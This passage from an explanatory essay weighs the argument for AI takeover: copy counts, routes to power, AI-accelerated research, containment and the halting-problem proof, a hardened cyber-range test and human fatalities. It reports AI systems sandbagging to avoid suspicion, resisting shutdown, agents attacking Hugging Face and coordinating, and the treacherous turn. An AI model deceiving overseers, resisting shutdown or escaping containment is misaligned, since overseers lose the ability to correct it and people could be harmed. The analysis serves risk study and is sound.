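AI systems might not need to be much more intelligent than people to gain a decisive strategic advantage if there were enough of them. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human skills would be "a civilization-level problem" if they were about as numerous as people and wanted to disempower humanity.

A company could run many copies of an AI model because training the model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips, and each chip can then run 20 copies at human speed. The company could run a million copies as soon as training ended. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a person, so together they would do the work of more than four million people.

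On these numbers, matching the human population of eight billion would take 8,000 times as many chips, or much more efficient models. Karnofsky's route therefore depends on how widely people install AI, which makes it slower than an intelligence explosion and easier to notice. But the AI copies would not need to match humanity in number if they held most of the important jobs in software, finance and weapons research.

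They would also have to act together, and Carlsmith objects that separate systems might prefer a deal with people to a deal with each other. Ord describes one way they might avoid this problem. If AI systems design their successors, a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one, so systems in many different companies might share a goal without having to negotiate. The Hugging Face agents organised themselves for a few days, but nearly all of them were copies of one model.

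In his review, Kokotajlo compares such a joint takeover to a coup. The AI systems would already be running important parts of society and would switch their allegiance at the same time. No single system would need a decisive strategic advantage beforehand. The relevant comparison would be between all the AI systems and all the people, not between the leading projects.

### From intelligence to power

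The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a step that all these routes share, from an AI system's capability to its power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have more knowledge and better tools, not better brains, and AI is one of those tools. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on their work, people who worry about superintelligence tend to treat more capability as more power and ask how to control it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions and regulation to stop capability from turning into power.

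There are four main ways in which it could do so, and each has places where it might stall.

Hacking is the most direct route to a decisive strategic advantage, since an AI system can do all of it from a computer. Stolen passwords can lead to money, secrets and more computers on which to run copies. But owners can change the passwords, restore their data and disconnect the machines, so hacking would bring lasting power only if the system could make use of its access before people reacted. Defenders will also have capable AI.

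An AI system could get people to do what it can't by hiring them, blackmailing them or convincing them that its cause is just. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, because they think humans are already close to the limit. One of Kokotajlo's readers remarked that nobody has ever taken over the world by persuasion, though some people have come relatively close. Those people could hold only one conversation at a time and had a few trusted lieutenants to help, whereas an AI system could hold millions of private conversations at once. However, its targets could tell each other what it had said, and rival systems could warn them.

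New weapons might make a small force stronger than a large one. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, lists advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyber weapons as possibilities. But after a weapon is designed, somebody has to find the materials, build prototypes, discover why they don't work and produce the weapon in quantity. Good simulations might reduce the number of tests, but a weapon that has never been used against a prepared enemy might still fail. An AI system already in charge of a country's weapons programme could skip much of this work, because people would have done the building for it.

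Industrial growth is the slowest route and the hardest to dispute. The same reader suggested that a system which controlled more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by ordinary military force, without exotic technology or unusual skill at manipulation. To reach that point, it would need robots, factories, mines and energy, which Thorstad also expects to hold up self-improvement. The buildup would take years and be publicly visible.

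### How quickly people hand over power

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that adoption is slow. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and the last takes longest. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, so AI would not get control of power grids or armies merely because it scored well on tests.

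This doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, describes a surge of interest in the original essay after the release of GPT-5, which had disappointed many people. It calls this surge strange and suggests that anyone won over by that disappointment might not have understood the thesis.

One good reply is that the least cautious organisations may matter more than the average one. In July 2025, the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. Competition for profit, and between the United States and China, gives others a reason to take similar risks.

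The other reply is that slow adoption limits only the power that people choose to hand over. Nobody had adopted the OpenAI research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against the industrial route, which depends on customers and permits, and weakest against hacking. But hacking by itself is the route least likely to lead to lasting control. A system that took over without anyone's cooperation would need a way to get from controlling computers to controlling factories and weapons faster than people could respond, and nobody has described one in enough detail to test. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* begins a series meant to fill that gap by assessing the plausibility of concrete pathways one at a time.

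### Would rival systems balance one another?

Another common objection is that other projects will always be only slightly behind and will unite against any leader. No country conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution, even though several were far stronger than most others.

Kokotajlo offers two answers. First, he thinks a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because the research depends much more on a few gifted people who talk face to face. Second, a successful coalition is in effect another project, which could then gain a decisive advantage itself. His first answer seems weaker now that so much of a laboratory's progress is contained in a trained model, because a model is a computer file that a frightened enough government could copy for an ally in an afternoon.

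A dozen evenly matched AI systems might prevent any one of them from dominating and still leave people without a say. According to Kokotajlo, any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. The great powers still divided most of the world among themselves. The balance of power protected them from each other but did very little for anyone too weak to be part of it.

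A balance of power among AI systems can protect humans only if some of the strong systems are on their side. That depends on the first link in the argument, which concerns whether developers get the systems' goals right. If they do so in most systems, those systems can help defend against the rest. Having many leading systems is less of a safeguard if they all share similar training and similar faults.

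### AI research speeds up

Until recently, both sides had to argue mostly from models and history. In 2026 there was direct evidence about whether AI speeds up AI development.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes this measurement in detail. METR guesses that AI is responsible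 for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR is nonetheless confident that growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

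Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows. Capability depends on both better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally,

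speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra arrives at roughly ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve. She warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

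Her calculation supports both Thorstad and his opponents. If ten times as much labour only doubles the rate of progress, then experiments and diminishing returns are already holding research back a great deal. But the rate still doubles, so these limits can slow the feedback loop without stopping it. Thorstad also argues that fast growth at one moment can't prove that it will last, and Ord agrees that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion.

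The square root in Cotra's formula is an assumption. Extra AI labour would help far more than the formula implies if researchers could replace experiments with more thinking, but would soon stop helping if they couldn't. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but got opposite results from their two models. In July, economists at METR (2026) reviewed the possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

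OpenAI's figures are more uneven. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the more complex work on the code that runs finished models. In September the company had cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run. People still chose OpenAI's research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

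This evidence counts against the view that AI could not meaningfully accelerate its own development. It also falls far short of Bostrom's fast takeoff, because a company that makes two years of progress in one is accelerating over months and years, with people still involved.

### The size of the leads

Faster progress makes any given lead more valuable. If capability doubles every year, a project with a three-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every six months, the same lead makes it about 1.4 times as capable. For that lead to make it 64 times as capable, capability would have to double about every two weeks.

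The lead would grow if only one company were speeding up. A developer that made two years' worth of progress each year, while its rivals made one, would extend its lead annually by a year's worth of progress at the old pace. METR's evidence doesn't show this happening. Its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, but METR gives two possible reasons unrelated to slow progress by rivals. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. OpenAI's agents are also taking over more of its research, so both companies are speeding up.

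The leading released models are close in capability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked them first and second. This closeness fits Hanson's expectation better than Bostrom's and gives little sign that any developer is approaching a decisive lead.

However, public rankings could miss a lead that a company keeps secret. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, hoarding their discoveries while still benefiting from everyone else's. Anthropic acted on a mild form of the same incentive when it redacted evidence because rivals might learn from it. It is also getting harder for outsiders to tell how capable even public models are. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)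 reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. If those times fell from months to weeks, a gap between companies that looks harmless today could grow very large before the next public release.

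## Whether such a system could be contained or switched off

A system that pulled far ahead of every rival would still run on computers that somebody owns. The fifth link in the argument is the claim that the owner couldn't stop the system by turning those computers off. Containment means keeping a system's effects within limits that people set, and the off switch is the last of those limits.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises several ways Bostrom discusses to limit what a system can do. Developers can put the system in a "box", with few or no connections to the outside world. They can run it on inferior hardware, make it depend on rewards that people control, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Bostrom thought each of these could fail. For instance, a system might not trust people to deliver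 the rewards, and a box tight enough to be safe might make the system useless, as it would if nobody were allowed to read a cure it had found for a disease.

### Copies, influence and dependence

A model is harder to contain than a person because it is a computer file that can run in many places at once. Turning off one computer doesn't stop a copy on another, and each copy is as capable as the original.

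People control the off switch, and a system that talks to them can influence what they decide. It wouldn't need the extraordinary powers of persuasion that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI will have. Operators who have had years of good advice from a system may believe it when it tells them an alarm is false.

People's dependence on a system can protect it from being shut down, even if the system does nothing to encourage that dependence. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being genuine and ignoring a genuine one would cost $100 million, so that ignoring the alarm costs $1 million on average. If the system is running a minor experiment, the operators should stop it at once. If it runs a payment network and a shutdown would cost $50 million, they will probably let it continue, and they will make the same choice at the next alarm. A backup system would make stopping cheap, but companies may not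 want to pay for one they never expect to use.

### The treacherous turn

Developers might also see no reason to use the off switch while it still works. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn" scenario, a misaligned system behaves well only until it is strong enough to win. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more capable, because it better understands what people want to see. The developers take this as a sign that their methods are working and relax their restrictions.

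A little probability shows why this would make testing so difficult. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is badly misaligned, and that a well-meaning system would always pass their test. If a misaligned system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass is reassuring:

P(misaligned, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%

If a misaligned system would always pass, the probability stays at 10%. Running the test a thousand more times doesn't change that.

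The scenario requires a system that cares about the distant future, knows when people are watching, judges correctly when it is strong enough to act, and never slips. Current models slip often. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans in messages that investigators later read. If abilities grow gradually, developers should see systems try and fail to hide things long before one succeeds. The model that submitted a deliberately worse answer to avoid suspicion may be an early example of such a failure.

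Such a warning is useful only if developers respond to it well. If they train a model until the suspicious behaviour disappears, they may have removed the motive or taught the model to hide it better, and the two results look the same from the outside. This also makes the treacherous turn hard to test, because good behaviour can never count against it. Evidence from the model's internals, such as Anthropic's experiments on whether a model believes it is being tested, is more informative.

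### Why there might be no second attempt

When a bridge collapses, engineers usually find out why and build the next one differently. AI developers can learn from failure in the same way as long as they can still shut down a faulty system and retrain it. If a system can prevent that, they have no chance to correct its first failure. Defenders of the argument conclude that alignment has to work the first time on a system that capable, and that success with weaker systems can't guarantee it, because those systems never had a real opportunity to take over.

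Even if the guarantee is missing, developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

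His argument depends on stronger systems failing in roughly the same ways as weaker ones. That is plausible for faults such as cheating on tests, which developers have seen in successive generations of models, but less plausible for a fault that appears only when a system can expect to win.

### The computability argument

In a 2021 journal paper, Alfonseca and colleagues make the stronger claim that perfect containment is impossible even in principle. They argue that even with an exact definition of harm and a perfectly reliable way to stop a program, people would still need a procedure for deciding which programs to stop.

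Let R be a program and D its input, which for a superintelligent system could include the state of the whole world. Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks:

- Harm(R, D) answers "yes" if running R on D would harm humans, and "no" if it wouldn't.
- Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm answers "yes", and lets it run if Harm answers "no".

Harm, the procedure that checks whether a program would hurt people, must give the right answer for every program and input in a finite time. It must also do this without letting the program affect the outside world, since otherwise the check itself could hurt people.

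In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists now call this the halting problem. Many cases are easy, such as a program that prints "hello" once and ends, or one that prints it over and over. But if a program searches for a number with some unusual property and stops only when it finds one, predicting whether it will stop means finding out whether such a number exists.

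The proof shows that a working Harm procedure would be such a method:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I can't hurt anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm carries out an instruction called HarmHumans, which does what its name suggests.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm reaches that instruction and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it, and nobody gets hurt.
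4. Asking Harm whether HaltHarm is harmful is therefore the same as asking whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

A program that reliably prevented other programs from harming humans would have to determine which of them would do so. No program can determine this in every case, so no such control program can exist. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, and that at least one of the instructions available to it harms humans.

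"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" also applies Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property if some programs have that property and others lack it. Being superintelligent is such a property, the paper argues, so no general procedure can detect it. The paper suggests that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

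### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every possible program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, HaltHarm runs a program T and then harms people, so if T only prints "hello", anyone can see that HaltHarm is dangerous.

People can sometimes solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, as an example from the paper shows. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all the simple programs of a given size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had been able to show whether about 40 of the programs with five working states ever stopped. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state program.

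Containment also doesn't require a procedure that classifies every program correctly. The Control procedure has to let every harmless program run, which is a large part of why it is impossible. A more cautious procedure could approve only programs that have been proven safe. It would block some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. For example, it could reject any program containing the HarmHumans instruction, which would block every version of HaltHarm without working out whether T stops.

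A time limit would help too. If operators halt every program after a million steps, a checker can determine whether T finishes in time by running it in isolation for that many steps.

Developers could go further and design a system so that they can check it. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for tasks such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this works only for highly restricted programs. They argue that people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that a system that takes in the state of the world can't be so restricted. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support this prediction about which systems will be useful.

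The theorem would also apply to people. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal computer, so no single procedure could predict, for every person and every set of instructions, whether following them would do harm. Prisons can still hold people because walls limit what prisoners can do, even if no one can predict what they will try.

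Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use ordinary software even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence will extend to superintelligence, partly because learning systems adapt and become harder to predict.

The more serious obstacle, which the proof does not address, is identifying harm, because real programs don't have an instruction labelled HarmHumans. Whether a new drug harms people, for example, depends on biology, on how doctors use it and on what happens ten years later. A checker might prove that a system will stop after a million steps without being able to determine whether its advice is safe. Practical problems like these may make containment impossible, but that depends on how well barriers work against real systems.

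### A test on a simulated company network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence about one kind of barrier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. A security firm helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, helped review its design. The models had to gain control of the network's research section without human help.

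| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test network had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". In April, the best model had completed an easier test, on a small and weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

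*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks or responding to them. One standard security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, didn't rely on cloud services. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or better supporting software could have improved the models' results.

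The test therefore shows that a carefully built network can fail when nobody is defending it. It doesn't show that the models could have kept control once people noticed them, or that they would have attacked without being told to.

The setup error is a weaker excuse than the missing defenders, because containment that works only when everyone sets it up perfectly offers little protection. People will make mistakes when they build containment for AI systems too, as Anthropic's testing partner did when it accidentally connected Claude to the internet.

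### Amodei's warning

Amodei had already warned in September about the danger, outside a test, of a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could control the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

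His two reasons are that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He also argues against treating the incident as one company's failure, since milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He therefore wants developers to slow down. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic has committed to, followed by coordination between companies and then between governments.

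Many security experts thought the prediction went too far. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Others objected that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking part in a hacking test with some safeguards off. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told the Associated Press that the agents had done what they were trained to do, and that the security around them was "extremely lax" (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

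Misra's point is less comforting than it sounds, because the company with lax security was one of the world's leading AI companies. An attack could also do enormous damage without reaching the whole internet. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri, another security executive, told Sabin that a persistent swarm could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

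But even hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be far from human disempowerment. Amodei's scenario would meet the damage threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise only if the total passed a trillion dollars, and it would show a failure of containment only if people couldn't get their computers back.

### The need for computing hardware

A swarm of AI agents needs far more computing power than an ordinary botnet, whose software does very little on each infected machine. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, the company that provides it can monitor them and cut them off. No company can cut off agents that use a model anyone can download, but somebody still has to provide the hardware.

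AISI's figures give a rough idea of how much the need for computing power would constrain such a system. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. At that price, running a thousand agents for a year would cost about $96 million, and running a million would cost about $96 billion. A system that stole its computing power would avoid this cost, but the owners of the hardware would lose the use of it and have good reason to investigate.

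Hardware is therefore a strong limit on the scenario with millions of copies, but a weaker one on a group the size of the Hugging Face swarm, which had about 1,200 agents. The limit also weakens as models get cheaper to run. GPT-6 Astra's successor cost about the same per hour but did the job in just over a third of the time.

Society's dependence on data centres also makes it harder to switch off such a system. Authorities that didn't know where its copies were running might have to shut down entire data centres, cutting off the hospitals and banks that relied on them.

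### Detection and response

Nobody was defending AISI's simulated network, but real organisations vary widely in how well they respond to attacks. In August 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of simulated attacks on a water facility and a government organisation. The human attackers got into both (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). The water facility quickly isolated them so they could go no further, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

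Acting on alerts matters even more with AI agents, because they can keep trying. Suppose a developer has three independent safeguards, and each one catches 90% of harmful attempts. An attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the developer blocks each failed attempt but lets the system continue, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is

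1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer shuts the system down for good the first time a safeguard catches it, its chance of getting past the safeguards stays at 0.1%, because it never gets a second try. Each time the developer restarts it without fixing the problem, it gets another try. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI didn't stop its tests until eleven days after agents had begun contacting one another.

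Real safeguards are rarely independent, since one mistake can disable several at once. A system capable of a treacherous turn would also wait for a good opportunity instead of making many clumsy attempts. The calculation is most reassuring about systems like today's, which reveal a great deal before they do serious harm.

### AI in defence

AI can also help defenders, though perhaps less than it helps attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC. An attack either works or doesn't, and that clear signal of success is ideal for an automated system, whereas a defender often can't tell whether an action helped. An attacker also loses little when an attack fails, but a bad defensive decision can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve every defensive decision.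 Chismon thinks organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them, although the NCSC is working on a system to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

AI is better suited to finding flaws in advance, so that defenders can fix them before criminals or a misaligned system can use them. The head of the NCSC said in November that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

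But many organisations are slow to install the fixes. Later that month, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and none of the weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Chismon's argument applies less to a company containing its own experimental model. Stopping a test by mistake wastes a few hundred dollars of computing, so an automatic system can safely stop the test at the slightest suspicion. Once millions of customers rely on the model, a mistaken shutdown would disrupt their work, and the company is in the same position as Chismon's defenders. Containment is therefore likely to be easiest before release and to get harder as the model becomes useful.

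### When resisting shutdown matters

Thorstad's objection to the theorems on shutdown applies here too. A system that resists shutdown causes a catastrophe only if it does something catastrophic while it stays on. A system whose worst fault is caring slightly too much about green tea doesn't threaten humanity by refusing to shut down.

Not every case of shutdown resistance should be treated as a step towards takeover. In Google DeepMind's experiments, for example, Gemini's resistance was mostly aimed at finishing its maths problems. A failure of containment adds to the danger only if the earlier steps in the argument also hold.

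An off switch is most valuable when nobody knows whether a system's goals are dangerous, because developers who can always stop the system don't have to be right about its goals in advance. A small fault can also become a serious one if the system resists correction. An assistant that gives slightly too little weight to people's wishes may do no noticeable harm, and its developers could correct it in the next round of training. If it prevents them from doing so and later runs much of the economy, the same fault could affect everyone.

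## Whether takeover would be a catastrophe

The last step in the argument is the claim that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems took control and people could never get it back. Public warnings tend to skip this step. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic researchers warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) went straight to how this might happen. But people could also survive a takeover with no say in what happens to them, or live comfortably while AI systems decided everything beyond Earth.

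### What people would lose

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three kinds of loss:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- *Incapacitation*: people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

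People could suffer one of these harms without the others. For example, an AI system might employ most of the world's workers on generous terms. Bales would call this domination because the system uses its power for its own purposes, unlike a good basketball coach, who directs the players for their benefit. But the workers might still have pleasant lives.

None of these losses follows automatically from AI systems becoming powerful. Domination involves power over someone else, but instrumental convergence is about the power to achieve goals, which one party can gain without taking it from another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while everyone else benefits. Bales therefore looks for specific reasons why AI systems' gains would come at people's expense.

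A system might have reason to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales notes that this may apply only to systems in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, because a weaker system couldn't control people and a much stronger one would have little use for their labour and face little threat from them. A system with open-ended goals might also take the resources people live on, and this danger doesn't shrink as systems get stronger. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if systems have the vast ambitions and overwhelming ability that Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

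In one milder takeover scenario, people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. The systems might leave Earth alone because they cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons that could survive a first strike. Everyone might live well, but humanity would influence almost nothing that happened afterwards. This could still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

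### Why a system in control might kill everyone

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the usual reasons to expect that an AI indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy, and the AI will extract that energy if doing so yields more than it takes, even though the rest of the solar system contains far more. The AI could also kill people indirectly, for example by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze Earth.

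People might also build another superintelligence, which could be a serious rival to the first even if people were not. In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first system would want to permanently remove people's ability to build one, or become so strong that no newcomer could inconvenience it. The same reasoning applies to a group of AI systems that had agreed to share the world, since each newcomer would reduce their shares. The AI systems could supervise people instead of killing them, but Soares expects killing to be easier.

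Soares doesn't expect trade to save people once a system can turn their atoms into better trading partners. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and those that remain survive because some people enjoy having them around. A system that cared about people in that way would spare them, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

### The cost of sparing humanity

Paul Christiano replied that the chance of a takeover killing billions of people was more like 50% than 99%, and that Soares should talk in numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase a system's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Much of what a system would lose by sparing people would come from delay, because it would have to expand its industry without ruining their habitat. He thought the delay would be more like a month than a year. A system planning to use its resources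 for ten billion years would lose about one part in 120 billion by waiting a month.

Even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough for an AI system to spare people. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected AI systems to have messy preferences too, and saw no good reason to be confident that they would care less than that about human survival. A system might also protect people for the sake of trade or out of caution, if it expected to meet other civilisations that cared what happened to humans. Soares agreed that a system might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

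Soares said his post was only about completely indifferent systems. He thought it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. He also thought the difference between oblivion and a small future in an alien zoo mattered little compared with what happened to the rest of the universe. Another participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed, so a warning that everyone will die should be accurate.

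In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky rejects the argument that a superintelligence would spare Earth because it would give up very little by doing so. If a system enclosed the Sun, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford it.

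The comparison with Arnault shows that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. But Christiano claimed that an AI would probably have a weak motive to spare humanity, and that a weak motive would be enough because so few resources are needed. Arnault might refuse to give a stranger $77 and still pay $77 to save the stranger's life.

A tiny share can also be a huge absolute amount. Suppose a system expects to calculate 10³⁰ digits of pi and would lose a billionth of them by sparing humanity. It will spare humanity only if it values human survival more than 10²¹ digits. This is Thorstad's rapid swamping again, so "slight concern" is enough only if "slight" is measured against everything the system could achieve rather than against one more digit.

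Ryan Greenblatt puts rough probabilities on these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that it exists and protects people from the side effects of industry, such as boiling oceans, is then

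0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

A small motive to protect people could be insufficient if an AI system is impatient or has competitors. If a system cares only about the next ten years, a month's delay uses up one part in 120 of that time, compared with one part in 120 billion if it cares about the next ten billion years. If industrial output doubles every month, a system that waits a month to protect people will have half the output of a rival that doesn't. Christiano considered conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected such conflicts to be short because one system would soon gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, one of Christiano's main reasons for expecting deaths becomes weaker, since a system without rivals can wait without falling behind.

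A small motive would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might be the easiest way to win. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 15% from industry, 4% from systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% from the takeover, or roughly 25% in all. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway:

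0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

He therefore expects a takeover to kill about half of all people on average.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader put the chance that a system would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would reduce the 68% to 12% at most. The reader argued that developers who had instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. But if models absorb humanlike motives from human writing, as Amodei thinks, a system could want power badly enough to take it and still dislike killing people.

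### RAND's study of extinction

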